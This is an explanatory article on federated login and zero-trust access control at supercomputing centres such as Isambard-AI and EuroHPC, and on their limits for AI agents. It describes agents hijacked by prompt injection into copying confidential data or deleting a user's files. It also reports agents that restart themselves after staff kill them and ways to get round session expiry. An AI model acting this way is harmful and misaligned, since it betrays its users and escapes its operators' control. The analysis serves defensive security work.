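# Federated identity and zero-trust access control for AI and HPC infrastructure, and their limits for autonomous software agents

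## How shared computing centres decide who may do what

Universities and national laboratories run supercomputers on which hundreds or thousands of people from many organisations share processors and storage. Each centre therefore has to decide who may log in, which files they may read and how much computing time they may use. Access control is the name for these decisions and the mechanisms that carry them out. In high-performance computing (HPC), it has traditionally been based on the person's identity. The centre establishes who someone is, and the operating system then allows whatever that person's account permits.

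Research centres now also run artificial intelligence work on their shared machines, and some users hand that work to agents. An agent is software driven by a language model that chooses its own actions while it runs, and it often uses credentials that a centre issued to a person. Checking those credentials can show whose account a request comes from, but not what the request is for. The centre may therefore be unable to tell whether an agent is doing its assigned job or something else that the account allows. How far any control can solve this problem is an open question, and the answer depends on how the machines and their logins work.

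### Inside a supercomputer

A supercomputer is a collection of separate computers, called nodes, joined by a very fast network. It can have anywhere from a few to tens of thousands of compute nodes, according to *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each compute node has processors, memory and a network card, as an ordinary server does. Many also have graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training AI models.

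Users normally begin by connecting to a login node, usually through SSH (Secure Shell), a protocol for typing commands on a remote machine. There they prepare their files and write a job script, a short text file specifying how many compute nodes the work needs, for how long, and which programs to run. They submit the script to the scheduler, often a program called Slurm, which queues the job and starts it on compute nodes when enough are free. The job runs with the user's permissions, even if it starts hours later, when the user is no longer connected.

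Login nodes and compute nodes share a parallel filesystem, which spreads files over many storage servers so that thousands of processes can read and write at once, at up to terabytes per second.

Permissions on such a machine come from Unix, the family of operating systems that nearly all supercomputers use. Each user has an account and belongs to one or more groups. Each file has an owner, a group and settings that determine whether the owner, the group or everyone else may read, change or run it. Centres commonly create a group for each research project so that colleagues can share data. The project also has a budget of computing time, called an allocation, and the centre charges each job against it. File permissions and allocations do not record what a job is supposed to achieve.

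Guo and colleagues point out that file permissions and the operating system's own enforcement are often the only boundaries between one user and another. The scheduler acts on behalf of every user, so an attacker who takes it over gains far more than one person's access. The filesystem usually relies on each connected node to enforce permissions, so an attacker who connects their own machine can ignore them and control all the data.

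### Why a local account and a key stopped being enough

Under the older arrangement, every user had a separate account at every centre and logged in with an SSH key. The key is a pair of files, with the public half stored at the centre and the private half on the user's laptop. Anyone who copies the private half (and learns its passphrase, if it has one) can ordinarily log in as that user until somebody removes the public half from the account.

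Managing user accounts was a problem before AI became a large part of the workload. *Securing HPC using Federated Authentication* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2019) describes a supercomputing centre at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with more than 1,000 users from tens of organisations. Password resets, identity checks and group assignments took up a large share of the administrators' time. Separate local accounts also have a security weakness, because the computing centre may not find out when a researcher leaves their university.

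AI and data-heavy science then brought ways of working that did not suit the terminal and the job queue. Many researchers use Jupyter notebooks, web pages where they write and run code a piece at a time, so the supercomputer has to accept logins from a browser. They also bring containers, which bundle a program with the libraries it needs. In *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*, Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024) expected many AI users to be using containers already when they arrived. A container saves the user a difficult installation, but it can also hide vulnerable software from the centre's auditing tools.

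Other users wanted to run their work without a person present. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory began a three-year project in 2019 to connect telescopes, microscopes and other instruments to its supercomputing centre, NERSC. Before that, a NERSC staff member had to be present to supervise data movement and analysis for experiments at one X-ray facility. Bard, Snavely and colleagues (2022) reported in *LBNL Superfacility Project Report* that, by the end of the project, five of the eight participating science teams had demonstrated pipelines that analysed data at large scale without routine human intervention. One pipeline processes up to 50 telescope exposures a night, with results due by morning. The pipelines needed notebooks, container-based web services and an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A program running unattended cannot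 approve a prompt on somebody's phone, so someone has to give it a credential in advance.

Centres also came to serve staff of companies and government bodies, who have no university account for a centre to rely on. Prout and colleagues partly solved this by accepting smart cards from the US government's system of digital certificates, which companies can also join by agreement.

### Logging in through another organisation

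Federated identity is an arrangement in which a service accepts a login made at another organisation, such as the user's university. The organisation that checks who a person is and vouches for them is the identity provider. A federation is the body of members that have agreed to accept one another's statements, and it publishes a signed list of them with their cryptographic keys. In the version that Prout and colleagues built, which uses a standard called SAML, a login goes as follows:

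1. The user opens the computing centre's web page and picks their home organisation from a menu.
2. The centre's service redirects the browser to that organisation's identity provider, with a signed request that identifies the service.
3. The identity provider confirms that the service belongs to the federation and then checks the user, typically with a password and a second factor such as a phone prompt. The password never reaches the computing centre.
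4. The identity provider sends back, through the browser, a signed statement called an assertion. It normally carries attributes of the user, such as an identifier, a name, an email address and an affiliation.
5. The service checks the signature against the key in the federation's list, then looks for the identifier in its own database and finds the matching local account.
6. The service opens a session for the browser. Many newer systems also issue an access token at this point, a signed and usually short-lived piece of data that a program presents to show what it may do.

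With thousands of organisations involved, connecting every service directly to every identity provider is impractical, so many research infrastructures put a proxy between them. The service redirects the user to the proxy, the proxy sends them on to their university, and the assertion returns by the same route. Each service then has only one connection to maintain. The proxy can also give a person the same lasting identifier at every service, even if they have several logins. Alam and colleagues count more than 80 national federations and over 8,000 identity and service providers in eduGAIN, which links federations around the world. They say eduGAIN's main weakness for a supercomputing centre is that it offers little control over how carefully each member has checked its people.

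The login combines two decisions made by different organisations. The university handles authentication, which establishes who is acting, and the computing centre handles authorisation, which determines what that actor may do. For example, the university can confirm that a person is one of its doctoral students, but only the computing centre can decide whether that student may use 500 GPUs.

Prout and colleagues found that many universities, concerned for their users' privacy, released no attributes at all. Their assertions confirmed that a valid member of the university had logged in but not which one, so the team could not use them to find the user's account. An agreed category of research services, to which universities release a limited set of attributes, solved the problem for the identity providers that supported it, roughly one third of those in the US federation in 2019. The team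 had to contact each of the other institutions and ask.

Users' permissions after login matter as much as the login itself. The web portal at Lincoln Laboratory runs with the system permissions of the logged-in user, so nobody can do more through the browser than through an SSH session. This is a sensible safeguard because it prevents users from bypassing file permissions through the portal. It also means that federation changed how people log in without changing what their accounts can access.

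### Zero trust

The traditional way to protect an organisation's network was to guard its edge with firewalls and to treat whatever was inside as safe. An attacker who got past the edge could then move about freely. Zero trust is a security design in which no request is trusted for where it comes from, and each is checked against policy. The standard account is that of Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, also a NIST publication. They set out seven tenets, which in plain words are these:

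1. Every source of data and every computing service counts as a resource that needs protection.
2. All communication gets the same protection, whether it starts inside or outside the organisation's own network.
3. The organisation grants access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege needed to complete the task. Access to one resource does not bring access to another.
4. A policy that can change with circumstances decides each request. It takes account of the requester's identity and the state of the software and device, and it may also use behaviour and surroundings.
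5. The organisation monitors the condition of all the devices and software that it owns or that connect to it.
6. Authentication and authorisation come before access, and the organisation can repeat them while the access lasts.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its devices, network and traffic, and uses it to improve its security.

Two components put the tenets into effect. The policy decision point decides whether to grant a request. The policy enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource, and it opens, monitors and closes the connection according to that decision. It cannot apply further checks to traffic that has already passed it. Rose and colleagues compare the area behind it to an airport's boarding area, where everyone who has passed security mingles and is trusted equally. They advise making this area as small as possible by moving the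 enforcement point close to the resource. If a supercomputing centre checks people only at the login node, this area covers the whole machine.

The third tenet mentions the task, but none of the inputs that Rose and colleagues list for the decision identifies the piece of work a request belongs to. The inputs are the request itself, records about the requester and the device, the requirements of the resource, and intelligence about current threats. An administrator can approximate the missing input by giving a person narrow permissions, but those permissions stay in place when the person moves to another piece of work.

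The fourth tenet lets policy use behavioural attributes as well as identity, including measured departures from a requester's usual pattern. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If requests from that account exceed 100 in a day, a decision point that keeps a history can raise an alert. A decision point that judges each request separately would miss the change, so an attack can go undetected as long as it stays within the account's permissions.

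This is a real improvement on checking credentials alone, but it compares activity with the account's past behaviour, not its current assignment. A researcher who starts a new project may therefore look suspicious for a week, while an intruder who copies 25 records a day looks like the personnel officer. Rose and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of stolen credentials that someone with a valid login may still be able to reach whatever that account can reach. Zero trust mainly stops them from reaching anything else.

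### Why supercomputers are hard to divide

Supercomputers are an awkward place to apply these ideas. According to Alam and colleagues, centres have typically built them around a trusted network within which programs run at close to the full speed of the hardware. The guide by Guo and colleagues offers a coarser division, into four zones:

| Zone | What it contains | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Login nodes, data transfer nodes, web portals | All authorised users and administrators |
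| Management | Scheduler, configuration, logs, identity services | Administrators only |
| High-performance computing | Compute nodes and their fast network | Users, through jobs that the scheduler has placed |
| Data storage | Parallel filesystems and archives | Administrators; users reach their files from other zones |

Only the access zone connects to outside networks, so a centre can concentrate its checks there. Some systems outside the United States also use this division into zones, including the Isambard supercomputers in Bristol.

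Zones separate users from the machinery that runs the system. Separating users from one another inside the computing zone is harder because jobs there need to run fast. A commercial cloud provider usually keeps customers apart with virtualisation, which runs each customer's programs inside a simulated computer. Large AI and simulation jobs need bare-metal performance, which means running directly on the hardware without that layer. Alam and colleagues found that they could not readily adopt virtualisation to isolate users on a system whose applications scale to thousands of GPUs. The fast networks also make separation harder because they let one node read or write another node's memory directly, which can bypass the kernel (the core of the operating system) and its protections.

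NIST has since published more specific advice. NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026), finalised on 4 May 2026, adapts 60 security controls from its general catalogue to supercomputers. The public draft of a year earlier, NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), states that encrypting traffic inside the machine may not be practical for now, and proposes using private networks that outsiders cannot reach instead. It calls for multi-factor authentication when users enter the system, but allows later connections between nodes without it, provided that the identity stays the same. Repeated authentication would interrupt long jobs, so centres often set no time limit after which users must log in again. A list of approved software may also be impractical, because users of many of these machines write and compile their own.

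The draft has one tight control, which limits users to the compute nodes that the scheduler has assigned to them. Otherwise it relies on role-based access control (RBAC), which grants permissions by role, such as researcher or administrator, instead of person by person. Rose and colleagues had advised against relying on roles alone and wanted privileges assigned to each individual.

These concessions all have good reasons. A simulation that runs for days, for example, cannot stop and wait for its owner to enter a code. But together the concessions let a single login cover a long stretch of activity across many nodes. The login is a fair guide to who chose the actions when the user typed the commands or wrote the program, but a poorer guide when software makes the choices.

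### Services, batch jobs and agents

Programs have acted for people on shared machines for decades, and the zero-trust literature allows for them. Rose and colleagues use "subject" for anything that requests a resource, whether a human or an application. For access control, however, it also matters at what point someone decides what the program will do.

When installing a fixed service, such as a web portal or a data-transfer tool, an administrator decides what it may do. The service performs the same few operations every day, so the administrator can give it an account that permits only those operations, and any departure from them stands out.

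A batch job is more varied because users write their own, but they write the instructions before the scheduler starts it. In principle, a careful centre could read the script beforehand and work out which files and how many nodes the job needs. The nightly telescope pipeline at Berkeley is an example, since it runs unattended but people decided on its steps in advance.

A user gives an agent a goal in ordinary language, and at run time the language model picks an action, reads the result and picks another. No complete list of the agent's actions exists when it logs in. It may also write and submit batch jobs, so a script that looks ordinary to the scheduler may be one that no person has read. The boundary between agents and conventional scripts is not perfectly sharp, since a conventional script can also branch according to its data, but its author wrote those branches.

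Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads, such as a web page or a file in a shared folder, that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. It can produce a hijacked authorised agent, which has valid credentials but which outside content has turned away from its assigned task. In 2020, Rose and colleagues warned of a similar risk with automated tools that help administer network security. An attacker might trick such a tool into performing a task that the attacker had no privilege to perform. They added that software may face a lower bar for authentication than a human user, for instance a simple API key where a person would need a second factor, and that how these tools should authenticate themselves was an open issue. Better authentication would make it harder to impersonate an agent, but it would not help when an attacker has tricked an agent, because that agent's credentials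 are genuine.

### Five things a control might express

An access control can depend on five kinds of fact. Identity is who is acting. Resource is which files, nodes or services the actor may use, and quantity is how much of them. Task is the assigned piece of work, and a task limit restricts the actor to the resources and actions that the work needs, a narrower set than the account's permissions. Intent is what the user wanted done, as distinct from what the credentials allow.

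Suppose a doctoral student asks an agent to retrain a climate model on one dataset, using no more than 200 GPU-hours. The student's account can read a dozen other datasets, one of them confidential, and the project has 50,000 GPU-hours left. While looking for documentation, the agent reads a file in which somebody has planted an instruction to copy the confidential dataset to an outside address, and it follows the instruction.

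Federated login does not block the agent, because the session is the student's own. The file permissions allow the read, because the student is entitled to the data. The copying uses hardly any computing time, so the allocation does not prevent it. A centre that monitors behaviour might notice an unusual transfer if the dataset is large and the student seldom moves data out. A task limit would have stopped the agent when it first tried to open the confidential files, because retraining the model does not require them. The 200 GPU-hours are also a task limit, but the scheduler will not enforce it unless someone converts the student's sentence into a scheduler setting.

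Existing tools can set task limits of this kind, at least in outline, but someone has to specify the file paths, node counts and permitted destinations for each job. Intent is harder to specify, because the user may never have stated it in full. If the agent finds the disk nearly full and deletes the student's earlier results from the folder assigned to the job, it has used only the resources the task required but still done something the student did not want.

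## Isambard-AI: one login and zero trust on a national AI supercomputer

Isambard-AI is the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), part of the University of Bristol, runs its 5,448 GPUs for universities, companies and public bodies across the country. In *Isambard-AI*, McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024) expected many users to come from commercial clouds and to prefer notebooks and web pages to a terminal. Alam and colleagues designed the access system for both kinds of use, and it also serves Isambard 3, a smaller conventional machine. Alam and colleagues have published the fullest account of federated login and zero trust on a machine of this kind.

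McIntosh-Smith and colleagues worried mainly about outside attackers, including sponsored hackers and corporate spies. They called for multi-factor login, role-based permissions, tokens that expire and regular penetration testing, in which testers try to break in to find weaknesses. They did not list a legitimate user's own software among the threats.

### Four domains

The design divides the infrastructure into four domains:

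| Domain | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Modular data centres | The supercomputers, with their login nodes, compute nodes and administrators' nodes |
| Sitewide services | Supporting systems, including the jump host that relays SSH connections |
| Front door services | The user portal, the authority that signs SSH certificates and the public end of the web tunnel |
| Security services | The collection of logs and the software that searches them for signs of attack |

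Internet traffic passes through Cloudflare, a commercial filtering service, before it reaches the centre. The services behind it also check the requests they receive from one another, so an intruder who breaks into the web portal should still face separate checks on the way to a login node.

These domains overlap with the zones in the NIST guide but do not match them. For example, the front door holds the access zone, while the data centres hold both the computing zone and the management zone. Alam and colleagues admit that the zones can be confusing. An administrator who is unsure which zone a component belongs to may apply the wrong rules to it.

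### Accounts begin with an invitation

Alam and colleagues put an identity broker in front of the services because they did not want the centre to hold its users' credentials. The broker is a type of proxy that many research infrastructures use.

Most researchers log in through MyAccessID, a European service that connects to their university. The design also includes an identity provider of last resort, which BriCS offers at its discretion to people whose organisation has no such connection. Administrators use another identity provider and must use a hardware key, a small device that proves its holder is taking part in the login.

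The national portal that now handles applications presents these options to ordinary users as two buttons. According to UKRI's *AIRR Portal* guidance, an applicant can choose a university login or an email-based one. An email login alone may show little more than control of a mailbox, so the centre then depends more on whoever approved the project or invited the person to join it.

That dependence is deliberate, because authorisation comes before registration. Someone with a valid university login cannot open an account on Isambard unless a project has already given them a place. *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*, a set of design slides by Williams and Alam from April 2024, describes the process. A funder awards computing time to a project, and the centre records the project's leader, start and end dates, capacity and description. The leader invites members, who register with their institutional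 identity. The leader then confirms that the person who registered is the person invited, since they will share the project's quota.

The invitation partly makes up for the centre's lack of control over universities' identity checks. A careless university can still vouch for the wrong person, but that person gets access only if they also have an invitation and the project leader doesn't notice the mistake.

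A portal called Waldur records projects, groups and roles. Project leaders can add members, researchers can use the machine, and the funder's staff can assess applications and track usage. Roles are time-limited, so access ends even if nobody remembers to remove it. They also separate the power to award computing time from the power to administer the computers.

### One SSH login, step by step

Isambard uses signed certificates instead of public keys stored indefinitely at the centre. The user still has a key pair, but the public half is of no use on Isambard until the centre signs it, and the signature expires. BriCS's *Log in (SSH and Clifton)* is the current guide for users, and it sets the lifetime at 12 hours. A login goes as follows:

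1. The user runs a small program called Clifton on their own computer. Clifton finds the user's SSH key and opens a browser at the portal.
2. The broker passes the user to MyAccessID and then to their university, which checks who they are. The user authorises Clifton to act on the result.
3. Clifton obtains an access token. It contains the user's email address, a short username and a list of their projects, with the machines and account name for each.
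4. Clifton presents the token to Conch, the centre's certificate authority. Conch checks that the token is genuine, converts the project list into a list of permitted account names and signs a certificate containing them.
5. Clifton saves the certificate beside the key. It can also write a set of shortcuts into the user's SSH settings, one for each combination of project and machine.
6. The user types a shortcut. The connection passes through the jump host, a hardened computer that relays traffic to the machines behind it, and reaches a login node. The node checks the certificate and opens a session under that project's account.

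An attacker who steals only the private key now gains very little, because using it requires a current certificate, and getting a new one requires a fresh login. If the attacker also copies the certificate, they have at most 12 hours to open new connections. The centre also no longer needs to find and delete old public keys when a researcher leaves.

The drawback is that the login nodes accept any certificate Conch signs, so an attacker who copied its signing key could make a certificate for any user. According to Conch's *Installation* guide, the program reads the signing key afresh for every request, so administrators can replace it without restarting the service. They would still have to make the login nodes stop trusting the old key.

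### The same login in a browser

A Jupyter notebook runs inside the supercomputer, on a node that should not accept connections from the internet. Users reach it through a reverse tunnel, created by a program called Zenith. A Zenith client inside the centre opens a connection outward to a Zenith server at the front door and keeps it open. Users' requests travel back along this connection, so the centre does not have to open its internal network to incoming web traffic.

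To start a notebook, the user opens the web address of the Jupyter service. The front door sends the browser to the identity broker, and the user logs in with their university as before. The broker returns a token that establishes their identity and roles. Once the token is accepted, the request goes through the tunnel to Jupyter, which starts the notebook inside the machine.

The user sees the same login page for SSH and browser access. After an SSH login, the user's computer holds a key and certificate that any program running as that user, including a software agent, may be able to use. After a browser login, it holds a web session for one service. This difference matters more for an agent on the user's laptop than for a person at the keyboard.

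### Administrators and kill switches

Administrators manage the machine over a separate private network, built with Tailscale, after logging in with an identity provider that ordinary users cannot use. Administrators who also do research have a separate user account for that work. An attacker who takes over a researcher's session is therefore not on the network used to reach the management tools.

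Alam and colleagues also limit each administrator's access by role. A storage administrator, for instance, need not control the login system. In their 2024 slides, Williams and Alam said the immediate priorities were a reliable audit trail and a smaller "blast radius", the damage that one compromised account or component can cause.

The design includes kill switches, which cut off access quickly when something goes wrong. All the systems send their logs to the off-site security services, so an intruder who controls the supercomputer cannot easily erase the evidence. An external security partner helps monitor the logs, and Williams and Alam planned to feed the results into the university's own monitoring system, which could trigger a network kill switch.

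A kill switch helps only after a person or a detection program has noticed a problem. Someone using stolen administrator credentials might trigger an obvious alert, for example by logging in from an unexpected place. An agent that works from the user's usual computer and reads files the user is allowed to read is much harder for monitoring software to detect.

### What the evidence covers

The team built the access system in under six months, while recruiting staff and assembling the first data centre. The main operational test in the paper is a training event at which 45 people used the system at once. This is reasonable evidence that newcomers can log in and that the parts work together, but it is not evidence about security. The paper reports no test in which someone deliberately attacked the system.

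Williams and Alam listed penetration testing among the work still in progress in April 2024. The trade publication TechInformed later reported that the machine's security measures included penetration testing and a full cyber assessment. The centre does not appear to have published the results of either, so outsiders can judge the design but not how well it has stood up to attack.

Alam and colleagues name two weaknesses besides the confusing zones: federation was still limited when they wrote, and there was little encryption inside the machine. Supercomputers commonly lack internal encryption, for performance reasons that NIST accepts in its guidance. This makes the outer checks more important here, because an attacker who got onto the internal network might be able to read traffic that had been protected on its way in.

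### From one machine to a national service

The limited federation has since grown. The AI Research Resource (AIRR), the British government's programme of public computing for AI, includes the Dawn supercomputer in Cambridge as well as Isambard-AI. *AIRRPORT* (Alam, 2026) describes the framework that now manages users and projects across the programme. Researchers apply for computing time, and funders award it, through the framework's public website, AIRRPortal. The project's partners include the developers of Waldur and MyAccessID, the two universities, and the government bodies that pay for the machines.

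AIRRPORT requires several checks before the first login. An applicant supplies information for compliance checks, and an allocator assesses the proposal. The owner of the computing capacity then approves it and leaves an auditable record. The centre makes its own checks before it grants access, and afterwards it keeps logs and accounts for the time used. People therefore consider a project's purpose once, based on a written description that may cover months of work.

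Account creation after approval is automatic. A protocol called OpenPortal carries messages between the portal and the supercomputer, and University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* reports that setting up accounts, storage and permissions takes seconds. First grants provide up to 10,000 GPU-hours, and awards for national science missions provide up to a million. The automation spares staff much routine work, but it also means that approval is normally the last time a person considers the project's purpose before computing begins.

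The published figures for use differ because they count different things:

- By February 2026, Alam counted about 900 projects and 2,000 users on AIRRPortal alone since its launch in July 2025.
- In July 2026, Gilham, Flansburg and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Ops*, a talk by the machine's operators, gave the current totals as about 850 projects and 3,800 users.
- University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* gives totals for Isambard-AI's whole first year of around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users.

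On any of these counts, the login system has far outgrown the training event. It is a working national service, and other organisations have adopted parts of it. BriCS has released Clifton, Conch and OpenPortal as open-source software, and StackHPC, a company that builds research computing systems, used Clifton and Conch to create an SSH login for federated cloud projects. Other centres can now inspect the code, which partly makes up for the missing security reports but does not replace penetration testing of a live installation.

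In February 2026 the compliance process for access to computing was in operation, but work on the one for sensitive data was still in progress. Alam showed plans for the organisation responsible for a dataset to approve access and review that access periodically. This would add a decision about the particular dataset to the existing decision about the project.

### A project account as a partial task limit

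Isambard-AI's unusual use of Unix accounts confines an agent more than any other part of the design. Under BriCS's *Acceptable Use Policy*, each person has a separate account for each project and may use it only for that project's work. On systems where a researcher has one account and a group for each project, a program running under that account can read the files of all those projects.

If a researcher belongs to a climate project and a medical one, the operating system treats her two project accounts as different users. An agent she starts in a climate session cannot open private files that belong to her medical account, even if a planted instruction tells it to. Ordinary file permissions block the request, so nobody has to recognise the instruction as malicious. These permissions limit the agent by task, but only at the level of a whole project.

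The limit is weaker at login. Conch's token lists all the user's projects, and the resulting certificate covers the user's account for each one. An agent inside Alice's climate session normally cannot access the private key on her laptop, so it cannot use the certificate to switch accounts. An agent on the laptop may be able to read the key, the certificate and the list of shortcuts. It could then connect to the medical project as easily as to the climate project, and both connections would be valid.

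How much an agent can reach therefore depends on where it runs. It is most safely confined to one project inside a session on the supercomputer, where the operating system enforces the boundary. BriCS has good operational reasons to keep agents off its login nodes, and it advises users to run them on their own machines. An agent running there can reach all the user's projects unless the user keeps the credentials away from it.

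The accounts do not help within a single project. In the earlier example, a planted instruction told a doctoral student's agent to copy a confidential dataset. If that dataset belonged to another project, a session on Isambard would block the attempt. If the dataset was in the same project as the training data and the student could read both, the account would give the agent the same access to each.

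The rules on where data may go have a similar gap. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* allow users to send and receive data only at locations that they have declared and the university or funder has approved. Copying the confidential dataset to an attacker's server would break this rule. But the rule relies on the user's promise, which an agent following a planted instruction may break. The university also makes users responsible for applying the protection required for the most sensitive government data it permits, and warns that the facility will not apply it automatically.

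### What a login proves after the first command

Multi-factor authentication gives good evidence that a person took part in a login. On Isambard the strength of that evidence varies, because universities run most of the logins and the Acceptable Use Policy allows BriCS to ask users for a further factor but doesn't require it to. Even the strongest login is evidence only that a person was involved at that moment. Alice can approve a prompt at 9 a.m. and leave an agent to issue commands for the rest of the day.

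Conch's developers state in its documentation that it is intended for interactive use by "a real human", but Conch cannot enforce this. It checks a token and signs a key, and the login node cannot distinguish a person's later keystrokes from a program's commands. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) points out that zero-trust checks likewise do not establish whether a hijacked agent is keeping to its task.

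An SSH session can also continue after its 12-hour certificate expires, because the server ordinarily checks the certificate only when the connection opens. Isambard closes a shell that has received no input for 24 hours, but an agent that sends a command every few minutes would never reach that limit. Batch jobs, too, can start after the certificate has expired.

BriCS addresses the first of these gaps with a rule that forbids users to leave persistent sessions running on login nodes, because such sessions let them avoid renewing their credentials. Staff may end these sessions without warning. BriCS specifically warns that trying to get around the time limit breaks the Access Terms, even when an AI agent does it.

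BriCS's fuller advice on agents, *Using AI agents with Isambard* (August 2026), tells users to keep the agent on their own computer and ask it to recommend commands. Users should check each command against the documentation before copying it into a terminal and running it. They must not give an agent their SSH private key or a persistent connection, or let it execute commands they have not reviewed.

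Users who follow this advice gain much of the protection that the login alone cannot provide. A person who knows the purpose of the work sees each command before it runs, and may notice that retraining a climate model does not require the medical data. The protection is weaker when the command starts a long script that the agent also wrote, since the user may approve the command without reading the script. Checking every command also removes much of the convenience that leads people to use agents.

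The login flow cannot detect whether users comply. A coding agent with access to a laptop's terminal can often run SSH by itself, and many people store their keys in a helper program so they don't have to type a passphrase each time. The agent may then be able to use the key without reading it. Isambard receives a valid certificate and signature whether Alice or the agent typed the command.

### What the operators have seen

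Agents had already become a practical problem by the summer of 2026. That spring, the number of users had multiplied and the machine had approached full capacity. In their July talk, Gilham and colleagues described processes that queried the scheduler for the state of the queue ten times a second, repeated text searches across the entire filesystem, and up to 477 copies of a simple monitoring command on one login node. They did not trace every case to an agent, and an inexperienced person with a script could cause most of them.

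These are not attacks, and the users generally had permission for each action. The harm came from quantity, which the project's budget of GPU-hours did not measure. In another case, a user accumulated about a billion small files and exhausted the filesystem's fixed supply of file records. The centre responded with a quota on the number of files, which was effective. Ordinary Unix tools could provide this quota, but only once the staff knew which quantity to limit.

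Stopping a misbehaving agent proved harder than stopping an ordinary program. Gilham and colleagues reported that some agents repaired themselves, so tasks came back as soon as staff killed them. The Access Terms allow the university to halt any program, slow a data transfer or suspend a user, and suspension is the more reliable remedy here. If the agent runs on someone's laptop, killing its process on Isambard does not stop the part that makes the decisions, which can reconnect until the certificate expires.

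The operators have also tried to influence agents before they cause trouble. They turned the user documentation into "skills", short instruction files that an agent can load when it needs to know how Isambard works. A skill might teach an agent to check the queue less often. The team was considering whether to place these files on the supercomputer, where agents would be more likely to find them. But it doubted that it could make every agent use them, and asked whether users or agents would get around them. Skills are a sensible way to help agents that don't know how to use the system, but they offer little protection against a hijacked agent, which has already followed instructions it should have ignored.

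The centre has more than 100 users for every member of staff, so it cannot review what each agent does and relies on the contract instead. The University of Bristol limits use to the research project as the applicant described it, and holds the institution behind an account responsible for all activity on that account, authorised or not. These terms establish who must answer for an agent's actions and give institutions a reason to supervise their researchers, but they give the login node no basis for accepting or rejecting a particular command.

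A narrower certificate would close part of the gap without a new login system. An issuer can limit an SSH certificate to a single account, a short lifetime, specific source network addresses, or one command. A user could in principle request a one-hour certificate for only the climate project and give the agent that instead of their own. The agent could then no longer log in to the medical project, but it could still read everything the climate account can.

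## MyAccessID and the EuroHPC Federation Platform: one identity across European supercomputers

Until 2026, a researcher with time on several European supercomputers registered separately at each one. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the European Union and participating countries jointly fund such machines, has procured 12 of them. Staff transferred every approved project to each machine by hand, and users had a different portal and credentials at each centre (Lanzanova, 2026, *The EuroHPC Federation Platform (EFP)*). The EuroHPC Federation Platform, first released on 15 April 2026, replaces these registrations with one. It relies on MyAccessID, the European login service that Isambard also uses.

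### From eduGAIN to one identifier

eduGAIN, which links national federations, sets no minimum for what a university must reveal about its users. MyAccessID UK's *FAQ* notes that many British universities release only an opaque identifier or an inconsistent set of attributes. A computing centre that connected to eduGAIN directly would have to deal with all these variations itself.

GÉANT, which runs Europe's shared research network, operates MyAccessID as a proxy that handles these variations for the centres. The proxy's discovery service is the menu where users find their home organisation, and its account registry keeps a lasting record of each person.

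When someone first registers, MyAccessID gives them an identifier of up to 64 hexadecimal digits. According to GÉANT's *MyAccessID*, every connected service receives the same identifier, which does not change over time. Users can also link several logins to one record, such as a university account and a national electronic ID. A researcher who changes university can then keep the same identity at the computing centres.

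However, the link has to exist first. *Getting Access to LUMI* (2026), course notes for Belgian users of the supercomputer LUMI in Finland, warns them to log in the same way every time, because a different login creates a second MyAccessID user that the system managing their projects does not recognise.

A shared identifier also creates a privacy risk, because services can use it to combine their records of one person's activity. In *Final Blueprint Architectures version 2025*, Apweiler, Ardizzone and colleagues (2026) advise giving some services a separate identifier where privacy rules require it. Supercomputing centres usually want a shared one, since they need to trace activity to a person.

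### The AARC blueprint

Apweiler and colleagues were updating the AARC Blueprint Architecture, a common European design for login systems in research. GÉANT built MyAccessID to follow it. The blueprint has five layers, which correspond roughly to the parts of the EuroHPC system as follows:

| Layer | What it does | EuroHPC example |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Checks who the user is | Universities and national electronic IDs |
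| Attribute services | Keep identifiers, group memberships and roles | Account registry and project records |
| Access protocol translation | Connects systems that use different login standards | MyAccessID's proxy |
| Authorisation | Applies the rules on access | Mainly the computing centres |
| Services | Do what the user came for | Login nodes, notebooks and workflows |

The 2025 version keeps these layers and adds a description by function. Identity management gives the user a lasting identifier. Collaboration management records which projects the user belongs to and in what role. Service integration connects this information to the services, and a centre can use it to enforce its own policies.

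The new version also describes an "identity-first" approach, which fits MyAccessID well. A service sends the user to the identity service to be identified, without reference to any project. If the service also needs project membership, the identity service fetches it from whoever manages the project and adds it to the reply. The blueprint therefore has a place for permission information, but what goes there is up to each infrastructure.

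### How well anyone has checked the user

An assurance level describes how confident an organisation was of a person's real identity when it gave them an account. REFEDS (2023), a body that sets common rules for academic federations, defines low, medium and high levels. These are separate from the strength of the login, since someone could use a hardware key with an account they had opened under a false name.

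MyAccessID gives every identity at least a low assurance level. It adds medium or high only if the current login provider asserts that level or otherwise qualifies for it. At the low level, a centre may know little about the person for certain. GÉANT specifies that users enter their own names when they register, although they must verify their email address.

GÉANT has listed assurance information as mandatory for universities since March 2023, but *eID assurance model suitability assessment* (van Dijk, Kuba et al., 2025) found that few identity providers supplied it. Universities had usually checked their researchers' identities properly, since personnel departments inspect official documents when they hire someone. But many of their identity systems were older than the REFEDS rules and did not store the information needed to report the result. A computing centre therefore cannot tell which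 users have been properly checked, and has to pay for another check or do without.

Export-control rules restrict EuroHPC's machines to scientists from certain countries, so the platform verifies users' identities itself. *The EuroHPC Federation Platform (and link with EOSC AAI)* (Öster, 2025) lists two methods, validation of a biometric passport and a national electronic ID. The platform also requires multi-factor authentication and supplies the second factor if the user's own organisation does not.

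Electronic IDs alone would have excluded many people. Van Dijk and colleagues report that over 90% of people in the Netherlands have one, but only about 22% in Germany do. In summer 2025, the network for using these IDs across borders had no connections for Ireland, Iceland or Hungary. A passport check avoids most of these gaps. IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre, tells users in its *EFP Account* guide that they must verify their MyAccessID identity with a passport.

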